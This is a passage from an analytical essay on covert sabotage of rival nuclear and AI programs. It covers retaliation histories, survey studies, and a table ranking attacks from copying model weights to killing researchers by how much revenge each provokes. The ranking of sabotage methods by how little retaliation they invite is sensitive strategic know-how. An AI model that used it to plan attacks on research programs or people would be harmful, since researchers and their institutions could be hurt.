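Some victims barely retaliate. After Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, called for the "definitive punishment" of those responsible, but no successful reprisal on a similar scale in the following months is publicly known. Syria did nothing after Israel destroyed a reactor there in 2007. Israel didn't admit to the attack until 2018, and Syria denied that the building had been a reactor, so both governments could act as though there was nothing to avenge. A secret attack makes it easier for the victim not to retaliate, but it is also a weaker warning.

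Iraq didn't retaliate militarily when Israel bombed its reactor in 1981. But the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid turned a hesitant Iraqi effort into a determined, secret weapons program with far more people and money. An attacker that looked only at military retaliation would have called the raid a success, at least for the first ten years. The equivalent for a small AI program would be a few dozen engineers disappearing from public view and getting a bigger budget.

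Iran tried to use its unfinished nuclear program as a deterrent. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, an article on the conflict of 2023 to 2025, reports that Iranian officials threatened for the first time to build nuclear weapons if Israel struck certain targets. As its other defenses crumbled during 2024, Iran came to see the program more as a weakness to protect. It quietly did more weapons work while trying to ease tensions. The article concludes that the program "invited, rather than deterred" attack.

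Two decades of killings and sabotage did not persuade Iran to give up the option of a bomb, and the danger of attack seems to have made it hide more of what it was doing.

### Which attacks make people want revenge

Survey experiments give some idea of which attacks provoke the most anger. In *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider gave Americans descriptions of attacks on the United States that had similar effects but used different means. People were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack, even when they thought it had done as much harm as a physical attack.

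Kreps and Das found in *Warring from the virtual to the real* that Americans were much more likely to support airstrikes in response to a cyberattack if it had killed people than if it had only cost money. Agreement between the two main parties about who was responsible also raised support for retaliation, by a smaller amount but across a wider range of responses.

These studies asked ordinary Americans about imaginary attacks, and leaders in a real crisis may behave differently. Nobody seems to have run the most useful experiment, which would compare reactions to killing a researcher with reactions to deleting a dataset. The ranking below is therefore inferred from the surveys and from what Iran, Iraq and Syria did.

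| Attack | What the victim notices | Pressure to retaliate |
|---|---|---|
| Copying data or weights | Often nothing | Low, since states expect spying |
| Corrupting data or code | A system that works badly | Low until someone finds the cause, then high if people have died |
| Wiping data | An immediate loss, but no deaths | Moderate: sanctions, criminal charges or a cyberattack in return |
| Secretly killing a researcher | A named victim and a public funeral | High, though doubt about the killer gives the government a way out |
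| Openly bombing a laboratory | Wreckage, and a known attacker | Highest |

Attacks on data and code are the least likely to start a war, but also the least likely to deter anyone, because they don't frighten people enough.

### Rivals with nuclear weapons

Most of the scientists attacked since 1950 worked for programs in Egypt, Iraq and Iran, which had no nuclear weapons. An attacker has to be more careful with a country that does. The 2018 American nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China would run that risk to slow an AI project. Ukraine's suspected attacks on Russian drone developers show that a nuclear power may tolerate such attacks, but the two countries were already at war, so Russia had little left to threaten short of using nuclear weapons.

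*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a wargame in which 580 players handled a crisis between nuclear-armed states. Teams differed in whether they had a cyber weapon against the other side's nuclear forces and whether their own nuclear forces were vulnerable to one. Fear of being hacked didn't push players into using nuclear weapons first. Players who trusted their own cyber weapon too much were the greater danger, because they attacked the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively.

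Sabotaging a submarine detector could alarm a rival because the rival can't tell what the intruder was after. Suppose a navy finds foreign code in the network that holds its sonar recordings. The intruder may only want to spoil the detector to protect its own missile submarines, but the same access could help it find the navy's submarines. Tampering with a protein model would not raise this fear.

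### When the victim is a company

Private companies build much of the AI that a saboteur would worry about, and a government may not retaliate on their behalf. In 2014 hackers wiped computers at Sony Pictures and published its internal emails. The American government blamed North Korea, but President Obama called the attack "cyber vandalism" rather than an act of war, and the government responded publicly mainly with sanctions. Between 2011 and 2013, hackers flooded the websites of 46 American financial companies with traffic. Many people saw this as Iran's response to Stuxnet and to sanctions. The United States charged seven Iranians over the attacks in 2016.

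A company may also keep quiet about sabotage. It has customers and investors to reassure, and American law doesn't allow it to hack the attacker in return. If it never reports the sabotage, its government can't retaliate and won't warn other companies. A small private program is therefore safer to attack than a military one, until the government discovers that it was depending on the private program.

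Companies also employ people from many countries, so an attack on one engineer may draw in a government that had no part in the rivalry. Italy, for example, might have been drawn in when a bomb went off at the home of an engineer who was helping Iraq.

### Suspicion without proof

An attacker may be blamed for deaths it had no part in. In 2026, commentators in several countries discussed unexplained deaths of American and Chinese scientists, some of whom had done sensitive work. Nobody has established that a coordinated campaign caused the deaths.

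Chance alone produces lists of suspicious deaths among researchers. If a country has 20,000 researchers on sensitive projects and 0.2% of them die in an average year, that is 40 deaths, and a few will be accidents, suicides or murders. Collecting only the strange cases makes them look like a pattern. Feng Yanghe, who developed an AI system for simulating battles at China's National University of Defense Technology, died in a car crash in Beijing in 2023. Many people die in car crashes, though it is understandable that his work might raise suspicion.

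A real campaign could hide among these deaths, but killings that look like accidents would not deter a rival, because the rival would not recognize them as a warning. False suspicion can do harm even without a real campaign. After a gunman killed Nuno Loureiro, a fusion physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in December 2025, *The Jerusalem Post* reported that Israeli officials were looking into a possible Iranian connection. The police soon identified the gunman as a former classmate of Loureiro's from Portugal, who had also shot students at Brown University. If they had never found him, the Iranian theory would probably still be around, and some officials might have wanted to act on it.
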